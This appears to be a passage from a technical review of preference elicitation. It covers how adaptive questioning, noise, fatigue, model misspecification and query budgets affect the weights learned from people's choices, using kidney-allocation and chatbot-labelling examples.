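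Adaptive questioning did worse with ten features. Keswani and colleagues found that when people dropped to one feature after 20 or 30 queries, neither adaptive method did better than random questions for the rest of the interview, and sometimes they did worse. The same was true after a complete switch. Smaller changes did less damage, and both adaptive methods stayed ahead of random questions if people kept their four most important features.

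All three methods keep the outdated answers in their estimates, but only the adaptive ones also use them to choose questions. Unsettled early answers are therefore a particular problem for adaptive learners. For example, once an adaptive learner has little uncertainty about how much dependents count, it tends not to test that weight again and may be slow to detect a change, whereas random questions keep testing every feature.

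These simulations always treat the newer weights as correct, so the results show how quickly each method adapts. Adapting quickly is an advantage only if the change in weights isn't caused by fatigue.

### Why some noise is worse than other noise

Keswani and colleagues also simulated people whose weights stayed the same on average but whose answers were noisy. With response noise, a person compares the two options correctly, and then a random error with standard deviation σ shifts the result. With preference noise, each weight gets its own random error on every query, with standard deviation σ divided by the square root of the number of features.

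The Bayesian method outperformed random questions even when response noise was high. With σ at 2, it began to outperform them after as few as 20 queries. At almost every level of preference noise, neither adaptive method did noticeably better than random questions.

Keswani and colleagues don't explain this contrast, but their formulas suggest two reasons. The first is that the same σ produces much more preference noise than response noise. An error in a weight has a larger effect when the options differ more on that feature, and the features in these simulations ran from 1 to 10. With ten features and σ at 2, response noise would make people choose the worse option on about 9% of random questions, and preference noise on more than 25%. So part of the contrast comes from how the researchers set the noise levels.

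The second reason is that a learner can reduce the effect of response noise by choosing questions with larger differences. In the kidney example, tripling the differences between two patients leaves the trade-off unchanged but triples the better patient's lead. This makes the answer more reliable under response noise, which stays the same size, but not under preference noise, which triples too. The Bayesian method's formula assumes noise of a fixed size, so it overestimates how much the method can learn from larger differences.

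A designer could find out which kind of noise matters more by asking people about both the small and the large version of the same trade-off. If their answers are more consistent on the large version, adaptive selection could help.

People may also become less noisy as they get used to the task. When Keswani and colleagues made response noise shrink over the interview, both adaptive methods clearly beat random questions. Adaptive questioning can therefore still work when early answers are unreliable. Those answers do less harm when the person's weights stay the same and only the early answers are careless than when the weights later change.

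### When the model leaves something out

The simulations also covered misspecification. The learner's model was always a weighted sum of the features available to it, while the simulated people followed if-then rules, let the importance of one feature depend on another, or considered features missing from the model. When the mismatch was small, the adaptive methods usually kept an advantage. As it grew, the advantage shrank or disappeared, and with if-then rules and few features, the adaptive methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse.

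A feature missing from the learner's data may do more harm when two options are nearly tied. Suppose a respondent favours younger patients, which adds 1 point to the younger patient's score, but the learner has no data on age. Age can't change the choice if the other features put one patient 3 points ahead, but it decides the choice if they are evenly balanced. The learner then wrongly attributes the choice to the features it has data on. An adaptive learner selects evenly balanced pairs, so it will collect more of these misleading answers.

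More data can then increase the error. The respondent from the last section cares most about a patient's first dependent, but the learner's model gives every dependent equal weight. Questions across the whole range produce an estimate of about 0.4 per dependent, which correctly values three dependents at 1.2. If the learner then keeps asking the respondent to compare two dependents with three, its value for three will fall to about 0.6, even as its margin of error shrinks.

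This can happen when the model can't represent the person's rule and the later questions cover a narrower set of cases than the system will face. If a random sample of questions resembles those cases, extra answers tend to bring the estimate closer to the model's best approximation of that rule.

Answers collected adaptively can also be less useful for correcting the model later. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Lowell and colleagues showing that data collected through active learning are tied to the model that chose them. A developer who discovers that a patient's first dependent counts for more than the others may find few answers about patients with no dependents.

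### What recorded answers can't show

Many tests of adaptive methods, like Zhao and Jun's experiment with human preference labels, reuse answers that people have already given. This is a fair test of how well an algorithm uses a given set of answers, and researchers can run dozens of methods on the same data without collecting new answers.

But the recorded answers come from people who saw the questions in a different order. If someone answered a question while fresh, the test uses that same answer even when the algorithm asks the question last. The test also misses the strain of answering one hard question after another, and it can't show whether an earlier question would have anchored a later answer.

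Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the savings, because the number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the scale. Suppose an adaptive method needs 25% fewer queries than random questioning in a test with recorded answers. If its questions lower people's scale by 13% in a live interview, it will need about as many queries as random questioning (0.75 / 0.87² ≈ 1).

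Counting queries can also exaggerate how much time a method saves. In the larger kidney experiment, people took an average of about 9.4 seconds on controversial pairs and 7.6 on uncontroversial ones. If adaptive questions averaged 9.4 seconds and random ones 7.6, asking 25% fewer questions would save only about 7% of the time. The real saving would probably be larger, since random questions include some hard ones.

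*Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (2016) describes a program that predicts a household's electricity use and picks each question to make the prediction more certain. In a test on recorded answers, its predictions over the course of the questionnaire were more accurate than those from a random order (a total error of 12.06 compared with 13.18), but less accurate than those from a good fixed order (11.45). Recorded answers can't show whether the program would affect people's willingness to continue, and the researchers hadn't yet tried it on people. They expected that seeing the prediction improve with each answer would motivate people to continue, but also that people might stop once it no longer changed much.

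*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Vossler and colleagues, 2023) compared adaptive and random questions with live participants, asking which COVID-19 patients should get priority. Each participant answered equal numbers of both types. One group got the adaptive questions first, and the other got the random ones first. Between the two sets, everyone solved three short puzzles, such as working out the price of a ball from the combined price of a bat and a ball. The puzzles were meant to reduce any influence of the first set on the second, and they also showed who was paying attention.

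Swapping the order prevents either method from always getting the fresher respondents. It can't show whether adaptive questions are more tiring, because the puzzles may tire people too. To test that, researchers could add a group that answers random questions in both halves. If people gave noisier answers in the second half after adaptive questions than after random ones, the adaptive questions would be the likely cause.

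## How many questions should each person get, and when should the questioning stop?

Anyone planning to elicit preferences has to set two query budgets, one for the total number of answers and one for the number of queries each person gets. A thousand answers could come from 1,000 people who answer one query each, or from 20 people who answer 50 each. The better split depends on whether the aim is to learn the average weights in a population or each individual's weights.

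### Averages need many people and few questions each

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much people care, on average, about a kidney patient's dependents. People differ in their true weights, with variance V, and each answer is a noisy reading of one person's weight, with noise variance N. If n people give m answers each, the variance of the estimated average is

(V + N/m) / n

More answers per person reduce only the noise, while more people also reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between them. But people cost money to recruit. If recruiting a person costs r and each answer costs a, the budget pays for budget / (r + a × m) people, so the variance becomes

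(V + N/m) × (r + a × m) / budget

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two terms that depend on m. V × a × m grows as m increases, and N × r / m shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √((r / a) × (N / V))

*Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A’Hern, 2021) gives this formula for medical studies that take several samples from each patient. If recruiting someone costs 10 times as much as an answer, and the noise variance is 4 times the variance between people, the best number of questions per person is √40, or about 6. The table shows what $1,000 buys when a person costs $10 to recruit, an answer costs $1, and V is 1.

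| Answers per person | People | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 77 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 62 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 45 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.23 |

The exact number of questions per person matters little near the best value. Asking 12 questions instead of 6 raises the standard error by about 5%, but asking 40 is as wasteful as asking one. In A'Hern's example, reaching a given precision costs 8,400 units with four samples per patient, 8,640 with three and 12,180 with one.

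The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a researcher with twice as much money should recruit twice as many people and ask each the same number of questions. Mathiassen and Bolin (2011), in *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment*, derive this result for measurements of workers' exposure to hazards, then let the costs change as a study grows. In one of their examples, the best number of measurements per person is 9 when each costs the same, but it falls to 7 and then 6 as the cost of arranging further measurements rises more steeply. If recruiting gets harder instead, perhaps because the most willing people sign up first, the best number rises from 9 to 14 and then 17.

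Noise that grows during the interview also lowers the number. In the $1,000 example, suppose that the noise variance rises with each answer by 10% of its starting value. If the analyst weights all the answers equally, the best number falls from 6.3 to 5.6. If the noise variance rises by 50% of its starting value each time, which is very rapid fatigue, the best number is still about 4. The effect is modest because the formula recommends stopping before most of the damage occurs. (Noise that is high from the first question has the opposite effect, since it calls for more answers from each person.)

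Most choice experiments found little fatigue in the first eight or so short queries, so fatigue will seldom determine how many questions to ask each person when estimating a population average. It does when tired people err in the same direction, as respondents in the household surveys did when they left out foods and activities. Recruiting more people reduces the noise but not that bias, so in that case a large study should ask each person fewer questions than the formula gives.

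### One person's values take longer

A personal assistant can start with an estimate of its user's preferences based on other people's answers, but it needs the user's own answers to learn how the user differs from them.

In the example above, six answers per person are nearly ideal for estimating the average, but they leave each individual's weight uncertain. One way to measure this is reliability, the share of the variance in people's estimated weights that reflects real differences between them. With m answers it is

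m / (m + N/V)

When N/V is 4, reliability is 0.6 after 6 answers, 0.8 after 16 and 0.9 after 36. A’Hern cites a hip test for people with cerebral palsy. Its reliability rose with repetition in the same way, from 0.22 for a single test to 0.46 for the average of three.

The right number of questions for estimating one person's preferences depends on how accurate the estimate has to be and how much the next answer will improve it. Recruiting costs don't matter, because the person is already taking part. Fatigue matters more than it does when estimating a group's average preferences, because a 36-question interview may continue well after the person gets tired.

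### What a tired answer is worth

In the logit model, the information that one answer provides about a feature's weight, if the other weights are known, is

s² × p × (1 − p) × d²

where s is the scale, p is the chance that the person picks A, and d is the difference between the options on that feature. This is the measure from D-optimal design, with the scale written out. Its inverse is roughly the noise variance of the answer. For a near-tie at a scale of 1, with options that differ by one unit, the information is 0.25 and the noise variance is 4, as in the example above.

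In a near-tie, p stays close to 50% however tired the person is, so the information in an answer varies with the square of the scale. If the scale falls from 1 to 0.7 as the person tires, each answer provides 0.7², or 49%, of the information it did before, so the person has to answer about two questions to provide as much information as one answer did when they were fresh.

Suppose the assistant's user answers 16 near-tie questions while fresh, which gives a reliability of 0.8, and then tires. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 20 more answers if the user had stayed fresh, but it takes 41 now that the user is tired, for a total of 57 instead of 36. If the extra questions tire the user further, reaching 0.9 in one sitting may be impossible.

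Clearer choices lose less information to fatigue. When one option leads by 2, the same fall in scale reduces the information by only about 26%, because the tired person's answer is also less predictable. This is a reason to ask easier questions late in an interview, when an adaptive learner would normally ask harder ones.

### Stopping when a question costs more than it teaches

Bıyık and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a learner should decide when to stop by giving every possible query a cost. The cost can reflect the time a question takes, how hard it is to interpret, or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The learner then scores each query by

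information gain − cost

The learner asks the question with the highest score and stops when that score is negative. For example, if the score is a question's information gain minus 0.1 bits, the learner would ask about the original kidney pair, which had a gain of 0.16 bits, but would not ask a question with a gain of 0.08 bits.

The paper includes a proof that this is the best time to stop. Suppose the highest score is negative, so no question would provide enough information to justify asking it now. The total information from any plan to ask several more questions is the gain from the first question, plus the gain from the second given the first answer, and so on. In the logit model, answers depend only on the weights and independent noise, so on average an earlier answer can't make a later question more informative. Each question in the plan therefore adds no more information than it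 would if the learner asked it now. Since that isn't enough to justify asking any of them, the whole plan isn't worthwhile either.

The other half of the proof covers the case where the highest score isn't negative. The learner can then ask the highest-scoring question and stop, which is at least as good as stopping immediately.

In practice, it is hard to decide how many bits of information to subtract for the demand each question makes on someone's patience. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this penalty on 100 simulated users so that the learner would stop at about the point where its estimates levelled off. On 100 other simulated users, the stopping rule came close to the best possible total of information minus penalties. Everyone in their user studies answered a fixed number of questions, so the rule remained untested on people.

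### When does the proof hold?

The proof covers plans that fix the questions in advance, but an adaptive learner can choose its second question after seeing the first answer. Adapting in this way can make two questions worth asking together even when neither is worth asking alone.

For example, suppose six candidate sets of weights are equally likely, each question costs 0.95 bits, and the person never makes a mistake. The learner has three questions available:

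- one that separates sets 1 and 2 from the rest (0.92 bits)
- one that separates sets 3 and 4 from the rest (0.92 bits)
- one that separates set 1 from the rest (0.65 bits)

All three scores are negative, so the learner stops. But it could have started by separating sets 1 and 2 from the rest. If the answer pointed to those two, separating set 1 would then provide a full bit. If not, separating sets 3 and 4 would. The two questions would yield 1.92 bits on average at a total cost of 1.90. The loss from stopping is tiny here, but it shows that the theorem doesn't strictly hold for adaptive plans.

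Stopping is still the right decision if questions become more burdensome as the person tires. When the burden of every question already outweighs the value of its answer, asking later would only worsen that balance. Noisier answers usually strengthen the case for stopping too.

But when a tiring question raises the cost of later ones, always asking the highest-scoring question can lower the total score. Suppose a long question has a gain of 0.50 bits and a cost of 0.20, while a short one has a gain of 0.35 and a cost of 0.10. The long question has the higher score, 0.30 against 0.25. Whichever is asked, two more questions will follow, each with a gain of 0.30 and a cost of 0.20, but the long question would tire the person and raise each of those costs to 0.30. The total score is then 0.30 with the long question and 0.45 with the short one.

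Practice is a more serious problem, because it can make later answers more informative. Suppose a newcomer to the kidney task answers at a scale of 0.3, and practice on one question raises this to 1. At first, asking about the original kidney pair would gain only 0.016 bits. If the stopping rule deducts 0.05 bits for each question, the learner stops before asking anything. If it had accepted a loss of 0.034 bits on the first question, it would have gained about 0.11 on the second. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum number of questions before the rule applies.

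The rule also depends on the learner's estimate of the scale, and an overestimate can end the questioning too early. Suppose the learner uses a scale of 3 and stops when the expected gain from another question is below 0.2 bits. After one answer to the original kidney pair, the expected gain from asking again falls from 0.72 bits to 0.16, so the learner stops. But if the person's true scale is 0.3, that answer provided almost no information.

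### Eight questions out of 131

Information about the weights is useful only if it improves the system's predictions or decisions. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a question by how much its answer should reveal about the person's answers to other questions. It learns patterns from many people's survey answers, estimates a new person's values from a few answers, and adjusts a language model to predict their views.

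VISTA stops when the best remaining question's score falls below a set fraction of the best score at the start of that person's interview. If the fraction were one-fifth and the first question scored 0.5, the system would stop once every remaining question scored below 0.1. The researchers chose the actual fraction using a separate group of respondents. Because the threshold is relative, they didn't have to express a person's patience in bits, but the rule doesn't account for how tired the person is.

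The main test used the World Values Survey, an international survey on subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. For each of 848 American and British respondents, the system chose up to ten of about 131 questions, then predicted the person's answers to eight others. It stopped after 8.1 questions on average. Those answers gave 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that came from using the person's full history of answers.

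The stopping rule contributed little to this impressive saving. With a limit of ten questions, it saved fewer than two per person. The choice of questions and the patterns learned from other people mattered far more, since a single question gave 43.5% of the improvement and two gave 70.1%. The paper's figures also imply that the full history improved accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Because the test replayed answers from completed surveys, it couldn't detect any effect of the new question order.

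Xu and colleagues compared VISTA with a standard adaptive test, the kind examiners use to measure ability. The test places each person on a single scale, picks the question that best pins down their position, and stops when the standard error falls below 0.30. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6.7 questions with 31% of the improvement. The main text reports 42% for the best of five thresholds, but the highest figure in the appendix is 35%.

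The comparison reflects differences between the two models of people more than differences between their stopping rules. A test with one scale can measure someone's position on it precisely and still reveal little about their separate views on religion, immigration and science. VISTA describes each person with 32 numbers. Adaptive tests can also track several traits at once, and one that did would have made the comparison fairer.

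VISTA's advantage was smaller on a survey of 858 Americans about medicine, science and their general beliefs about the world. VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions and achieved 62.5% of the improvement. The standard test never reached its threshold, so it used nearly all ten questions and achieved 58.3%. The difference between the two percentages was within the margin of error.

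### When the price of a question rises

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) presents a system that does include the cost of asking. The system helps someone find the best design when several goals conflict, and it has one budget for testing designs and asking questions. It can ask the person which of two designs they prefer, or ask them to change one feature of a design until the two seem equally good (an indifference adjustment). Adjustments reveal more about the person's trade-offs but are harder. Burnat sets their cost 15% above a comparison's, based on an experiment with 83 roofing professionals. At each step, the system picks the action with the highest expected benefit per unit of cost.

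To imitate fatigue, Burnat made each adjustment more expensive than the last. The cost of the next one was

starting cost × (1 + α × adjustments so far)

With α at 0.15, the eleventh adjustment uses 2.5 times as much of the budget as the first. The system asked for 38 adjustments and 32 comparisons, down from 99 and 60 when later questions used no more of the budget than earlier ones. The total fell from 159 to 70, and the system used more of its budget to test designs. Its final recommendations were slightly worse on average, but there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

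The system responds to the current burden of an adjustment but doesn't account for how each adjustment increases the burden of later ones. The long question illustrated the same weakness. The 38 adjustments imposed a total burden of roughly 165 units, more than the 114 for the original 99.

All the respondents were simulated. However many questions they had answered, their answers stayed equally accurate and comparisons never became more burdensome. Burnat acknowledges that real fatigue may make answers noisier as well as more burdensome to give. The experiment shows that a learner can adapt to a known rise in burden, but a designer would still need to measure how quickly that burden rises for real people.

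### What an answer costs now

Published prices for human labels vary widely. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents per label for people paid £9 an hour to check TikTok comments for hate speech. Comparing chatbot responses usually costs more. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, estimate that each pair costs 10 to 70 cents and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that commissioning human preference data costs $1.30 to $1.55 per example, based on what a 2022 project paid its workers.

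Time can be a tighter limit than money. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people averaged just under a minute per judgment. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes per pair because they had to read a difficult question and two long responses. The table compares these times with those for controversial pairs in the kidney study and shows how long the 36 answers in the earlier example would take.

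| Task | Time per answer | Answers in half an hour | Time for 36 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two kidney patients | 9.4 seconds | 191 | 6 minutes |
| Judging chatbot responses | 57 seconds | 32 | 34 minutes |
| Comparing two long, difficult responses | 419 seconds | 4 | 4.2 hours |

A limit of 36 queries would be generous for comparing long responses but needlessly strict for choosing between patients, which takes less time. Designers should therefore set the limit in minutes, then work out how many queries will fit.

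When people spend most of their time reading, it can be worth asking them for more than a choice. The annotators who compared long responses needed only 9% more time to also mark the passages they liked and disliked. Explaining a judgment aloud takes much longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, it raised the total to about six minutes per item, so a project that wants people's reasons may be able to collect them for only a small share of queries.

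AI-generated labels are far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that each example costs one to two cents, including generating the responses. For $1,000, a developer could buy about 770 human examples or 98,000 synthetic ones for training a helpful chatbot. They found that synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic results for two of three models on helpfulness, but for none on summarization.

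Those results came from an AI judge, which agreed with two human annotators on helpfulness 72% and 76% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. The results are good evidence that cheap labels can make a chatbot more helpful. But an AI label records what a model would choose, so it can't show how a particular person differs from what that model predicts. A project that needs to learn people's own values still has to spend its human-labeling budget on asking them.

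The allocation formula suggests that such a project should spread its human labels widely. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 annotators, who together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, so each averaged more than 100 a week. Suppose training an annotator costs $500 and a label costs 50 cents. If the noise variance is 4 times the variance between people, the best number is only about 63 labels per annotator. If people differ much less, so that the ratio is 100, the best number is about 316. Long stints therefore make more sense for checking facts or code, where competent annotators should agree, than for learning what people prefer.

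## Which designs keep fatigue and order out of the learned values?

Noise, order effects and real changes of mind need different remedies, and most remedies use up questions. A designer therefore has to know which problem an interview has before choosing a remedy. Setting aside a few questions as checks can help tell the problems apart.

### Checks inside the interview

A random check is a question that the program draws at random and places at a random point in the interview. Unlike adaptive questions, random checks don't get harder on average as the interview goes on. So if the learned weights predict the early checks better than the late ones, the likely reason is fatigue or a change in the person's weights.

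Random checks can also expose misspecification. If a learner's model is wrong and its queries were mostly about patients with two or three dependents, its weights may predict answers to the random checks badly from the start.

A designer can learn little from one person's checks. If an alert respondent gives the predicted answer 80% of the time and fatigue reduces the scale by a quarter, that rate falls to about 74%. Detecting the drop reliably requires roughly 770 early answers and 770 late ones, so the designer needs a few hundred people. The program should also ignore the check answers when it chooses later questions. If it uses them, leaving them out of the estimate to test it would bias the estimate.

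To check consistency, the program shows the same pair early and late, with the options swapped between left and right. Suppose 200 people answer a question twice and 50 of them change their answer. If the changes are only noise, about 25 people should switch in each direction. A split of 35 to 15 would be hard to explain by chance, and would suggest an order effect or a change of mind that many people share. The test works best on a question that divides people evenly, because on a lopsided question, tired people's answers drift towards 50%, which looks like a shift in opinion.

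In the snack experiment, people were less likely to repeat a choice when more time had passed between the two showings, so a designer should bring some questions back soon and others much later. Each repeated question uses one question from the budget. People who remember their first answer may give it again, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

### Starting from different questions

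If a person's first answer is arbitrary but they stick to it, repeating the question won't reveal the problem. The designer can detect it by randomly varying the opening question between people and comparing the groups' final weights, which adds no questions. If people's estimated exchange rates between dependents and work have a standard deviation of 6 hours, two groups of 100 people are enough to detect a difference of about 2.4 hours between the groups.

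Measuring the effect on individuals requires interviewing only some participants twice. In the earlier example, estimates typically shifted by 2 hours between interviews with the same opening and by 5 hours between interviews with different openings. If these figures are standard deviations, each interview has a standard error of 2/√2, or 1.4 hours, from noise alone, and 5/√2, or 3.5 hours, from noise and the opening together. The system should then use 3.5 hours as the standard error for everyone, including people it interviewed only once.

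### Practice, batches and breaks

Respondents' first answers can be unreliable because the task is new, as seemed to happen in the Danish travel survey. Starting with two to four unscored practice questions would keep much of this error out of the learned values and use 5% to 10% of a 40-question budget.

Unscored practice questions can still anchor later answers, so they should cover the whole range of each feature and vary randomly from person to person.

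Fatigue distorts trade-offs when some features come up mainly at the end, so the program should also test every feature early, in the middle and late. One way to do this is to choose questions in batches, shuffle each batch, and update the estimate only after the person has answered the whole batch. A mistaken answer then can't affect the choice of questions until the next batch. Shuffling also makes order effects differ between people, so they tend to cancel out in a group average, though not in one person's results.

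Asking questions in batches can waste some of them if the whole batch concerns the same unknown. Finding a number between 1 and 100 takes up to seven questions of the form "Is it above 50?" when the program sees each answer before choosing the next question. It takes up to nine in batches of two, ten in batches of three, and 99 if the program must choose them all in advance. But a batch can hold one question about each of several trade-offs. An answer about dependents and work reveals little about how much waiting time matters, so the program loses almost nothing by choosing both questions before seeing either answer.

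Spreading the interview over several days gives people a rest. It also helps when a passing mood affects a whole session. Suppose that such moods shift a person's weight with a variance of 0.3 from day to day, and that each answer has a noise variance of 4. Twelve answers on each of three days give an estimate with a variance of

0.3/3 + 4/36 = 0.21

All 36 answers on one day give 0.41, and no number of answers on that day could bring the variance below 0.3.

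The drawback is that some people drop out, as they did in the kidney experiments, and those who stay may tire less easily than most.

### Borrowing from other people

Another way to shorten interviews is to ask each person less and fill the gaps with patterns from everyone else. This reduces noise, but it pulls unusual people towards the average. In the simplest version, the estimate for one person is

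population average + reliability × (person's own estimate − population average)

With the figures from the last section, six answers give a reliability of 0.6. Someone whose true weight is 3 standard deviations above average will then get an estimate of 1.8 on average, compared with 2.7 after 36 answers. If fatigue lowers the person's scale to 0.7 on all six questions and the system allows for this, the reliability falls to 0.42 and the average estimate to 1.3. The people whose views differ most from the majority therefore need to be asked the most questions themselves.

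*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that data from one user may not help with another, because one may want concise responses and the other detailed ones. It also cites a proof that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can recover the population's average utility.

Spreading questions over more people is efficient, but asking each person only one question hides how strongly people feel. Suppose 30% of people prefer A to B by 4 points and 70% prefer B by 1 point. A leads by 0.5 points on average, yet at a scale of 1, only 48% of answers favour A, as would happen if everyone were almost indifferent. Asking each person twice separates the two cases, provided the answers are independent. People would repeat their answer 71% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the indifferent one.

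### Correcting the answers afterwards

A position term lets the model of the answers change during the interview. The log-odds of choosing A on question t might be

exp(−λ × (t − 1)) × (u(A) − u(B))

where λ is the rate of fatigue. With λ at 0.01, the scale falls from 1 to 0.68 by the fortieth question. This corrects for noise that grows steadily, and it adds only one number to estimate. The designer can add similar terms for a growing pull towards one side of the screen, or for weights that drift.

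These terms require no extra questions, but estimating them requires data in which position and content are unrelated. Beck and colleagues found that controlling for the annotator, the screen layout or the batch hardly changed the drift in their tweet labels, but these controls couldn't correct for the fixed order of the tweets. In an adaptive interview, random checks can provide such data. The analyst can estimate λ from many people's checks and apply it to everyone's adaptive answers, assuming that people tire at similar rates.

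Response times may help to show why answers have become noisier. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices, a person gathers noisy evidence about the two options until it reaches a threshold. Answers can become noisier because the person lowers the threshold or because the evidence weakens. Suppose someone picks the better option 73% of the time and takes 9 seconds to decide, not counting reading. If they stop caring and lower their threshold until they are right only 57% of the time, the decision takes about 0.9 seconds. If tiredness instead weakens the evidence enough to cause the same loss of accuracy, the decision takes about 9.7 seconds.

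Real response times are harder to interpret, because people also speed up with practice and may slow down when the options are close. A sudden run of very fast answers is a useful warning, but a gradual change in speed has too many possible causes to be a reliable sign of fatigue.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, infer attention from the choices themselves. They consider chatbot users who occasionally pick the better of two responses. The company can't check them with repeats or with questions whose answers it knows, because users write their own prompts. Instead, Cai and Li generate the two responses with two different models and assume that a user picks model A's response with probability

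1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick model A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a user with η = 0.5 picks A 60% of the time, and one who clicks at random (η = 0) picks it 50% of the time. The company has to learn μ separately, for instance from a few dozen expert judgments. Otherwise it can't distinguish an attentive user who slightly favours A from a careless one with an overwhelming reason to favour it.

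In numerical experiments, Cai and Li improved the models they trained on the data by filtering out less attentive users. But the method needs a long history for each user. Telling 70% from 50% reliably takes about 47 comparisons, so the method can't track one person's attention within a 40-question interview. It could also exclude people who read carefully and sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

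### Giving rare questions more weight

Reweighting corrects for the choice of questions, not for fatigue. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to make actively chosen data stand in for the whole pool of possible questions. When the analyst measures how well a model fits, answers to questions that the learner was likely to choose count for less, and answers to questions it was unlikely to choose count for more. The answer at place m gets the weight

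1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where N is the number of questions in the pool, M is the number asked, and q is the probability with which the learner chose this one. If the learner chooses entirely at random, every weight is 1. With 40 questions from a pool of 1,000, an opening question that was ten times as likely as under random choice gets a weight of about 0.14, and one that was half as likely gets about 1.96.

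Every question must have some chance of being selected. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the learner's scores into probabilities or choosing at random some of the time. The second option has a serious drawback in a short interview. If the learner picks the highest-scoring question 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, about 36 of the 40 answers will be adaptive, with weights of 0.04 or less. The four random answers will have weights of almost 10 each, about 98% of the total, so the estimate would lose nearly all the benefit of adaptive selection. More even probabilities avoid this, but the questions selected are less informative.

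Whether reweighting helps depends on the model. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to data that didn't follow one, reweighting brought the result close to what they would have got from the full pool. With neural networks that classified images, it usually made predictions slightly worse, because the bias from active selection had partly offset overfitting. A weighted sum of a few features is more like the straight line, and a large reward model is more like the image classifiers. Reweighting is safer for testing a finished model, where there is no overfitting to offset. It can't correct answers that the person gave carelessly or under the influence of an earlier question.

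### Rankings, reasons and open questions

Changing the form of the question can yield more information per minute. Ranking four options gives six pairwise comparisons and up to 4.6 bits, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two options, but a careless ranking spoils six comparisons instead of one. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most of the ten experts produced more preferences in the same time when they could compare groups of options. The group interface took more mental effort, but one expert called the pairwise version "slightly boring and repetitive".

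*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared six interfaces for judging text summaries and images. The number of rounds didn't differ significantly in most comparisons between pairwise and list formats. People were more likely to rate options equally good when they ranked a list, so lists should allow ties, just as pairs can offer an "about equal" answer. Rankings can therefore reduce noise for a given number of screens, but it's uncertain whether they save effort.

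Stated reasons help most in telling whether a late change reflects fatigue or a considered view. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an efficient way to collect them, tested in one of its experimental conditions. The system turned its three strongest inferences about a person into sentences, and the person confirmed or removed each one. A respondent who had stopped reading about waiting time could reject the statement that waiting time doesn't matter to them. The method is less likely to expose false precision, because someone with only a vague sense of how to trade off dependents against hours of work might confirm 10 hours or 14, whichever the system proposed.

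Language models can also write the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the method, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes/no questions, or invented cases for people to judge. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

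On all three topics, the yes/no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph people wrote themselves, though the study was too small to confirm this for the moral topic. For articles, open questions did significantly better than asking people to rate examples from a fixed pool. On a 1-to-7 scale of mental demand, participants generally rated the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and they found judging cases or answering yes/no questions especially easy.

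These ratings are encouraging, but five minutes is too short to test fatigue. Li and colleagues also found no sign that the interviews had changed people's views. They compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share after writing a paragraph. That comparison would miss opposite changes that cancel out, and writing a paragraph may itself shape opinions. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu", which shows why stated rules need checking against concrete cases.

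Later work has concentrated on choosing better questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) selects them by information gain and produced better film recommendations than simply prompting a model to ask. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, remove answers from a user's profile one by one and train a model to ask the questions that would restore them. In the *BED-LLM* test, language models played the film fans and another language model rated the recommendations, so the test did not measure human effort. Li and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers about articles and emails well, but not their moral judgments.

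Even a long interview can give a misleading picture of how someone decides. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) compared people's answers to related dilemmas with a language model's predictions from their interviews. People took a consistent stance on only 33% of the pairs of dilemmas, while the predictions based on full interviews were consistent on 48%. The model also did little better than chance at identifying who would be consistent. A system that relies on such interviews could therefore portray people as more principled than they are. Ending the interview with a few random comparisons would test the system's picture of the person and give everyone some questions that didn't depend on the conversation.

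### Choosing who answers, and when

When an annotator is tired, a project can send the next question to someone else. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated teams of 30 annotators and assigned each item based on the annotators' past accuracy, mood and fatigue. This produced 37% more correct labels than using past accuracy alone, but the accuracy of the trained models rose by only about 2.5%.

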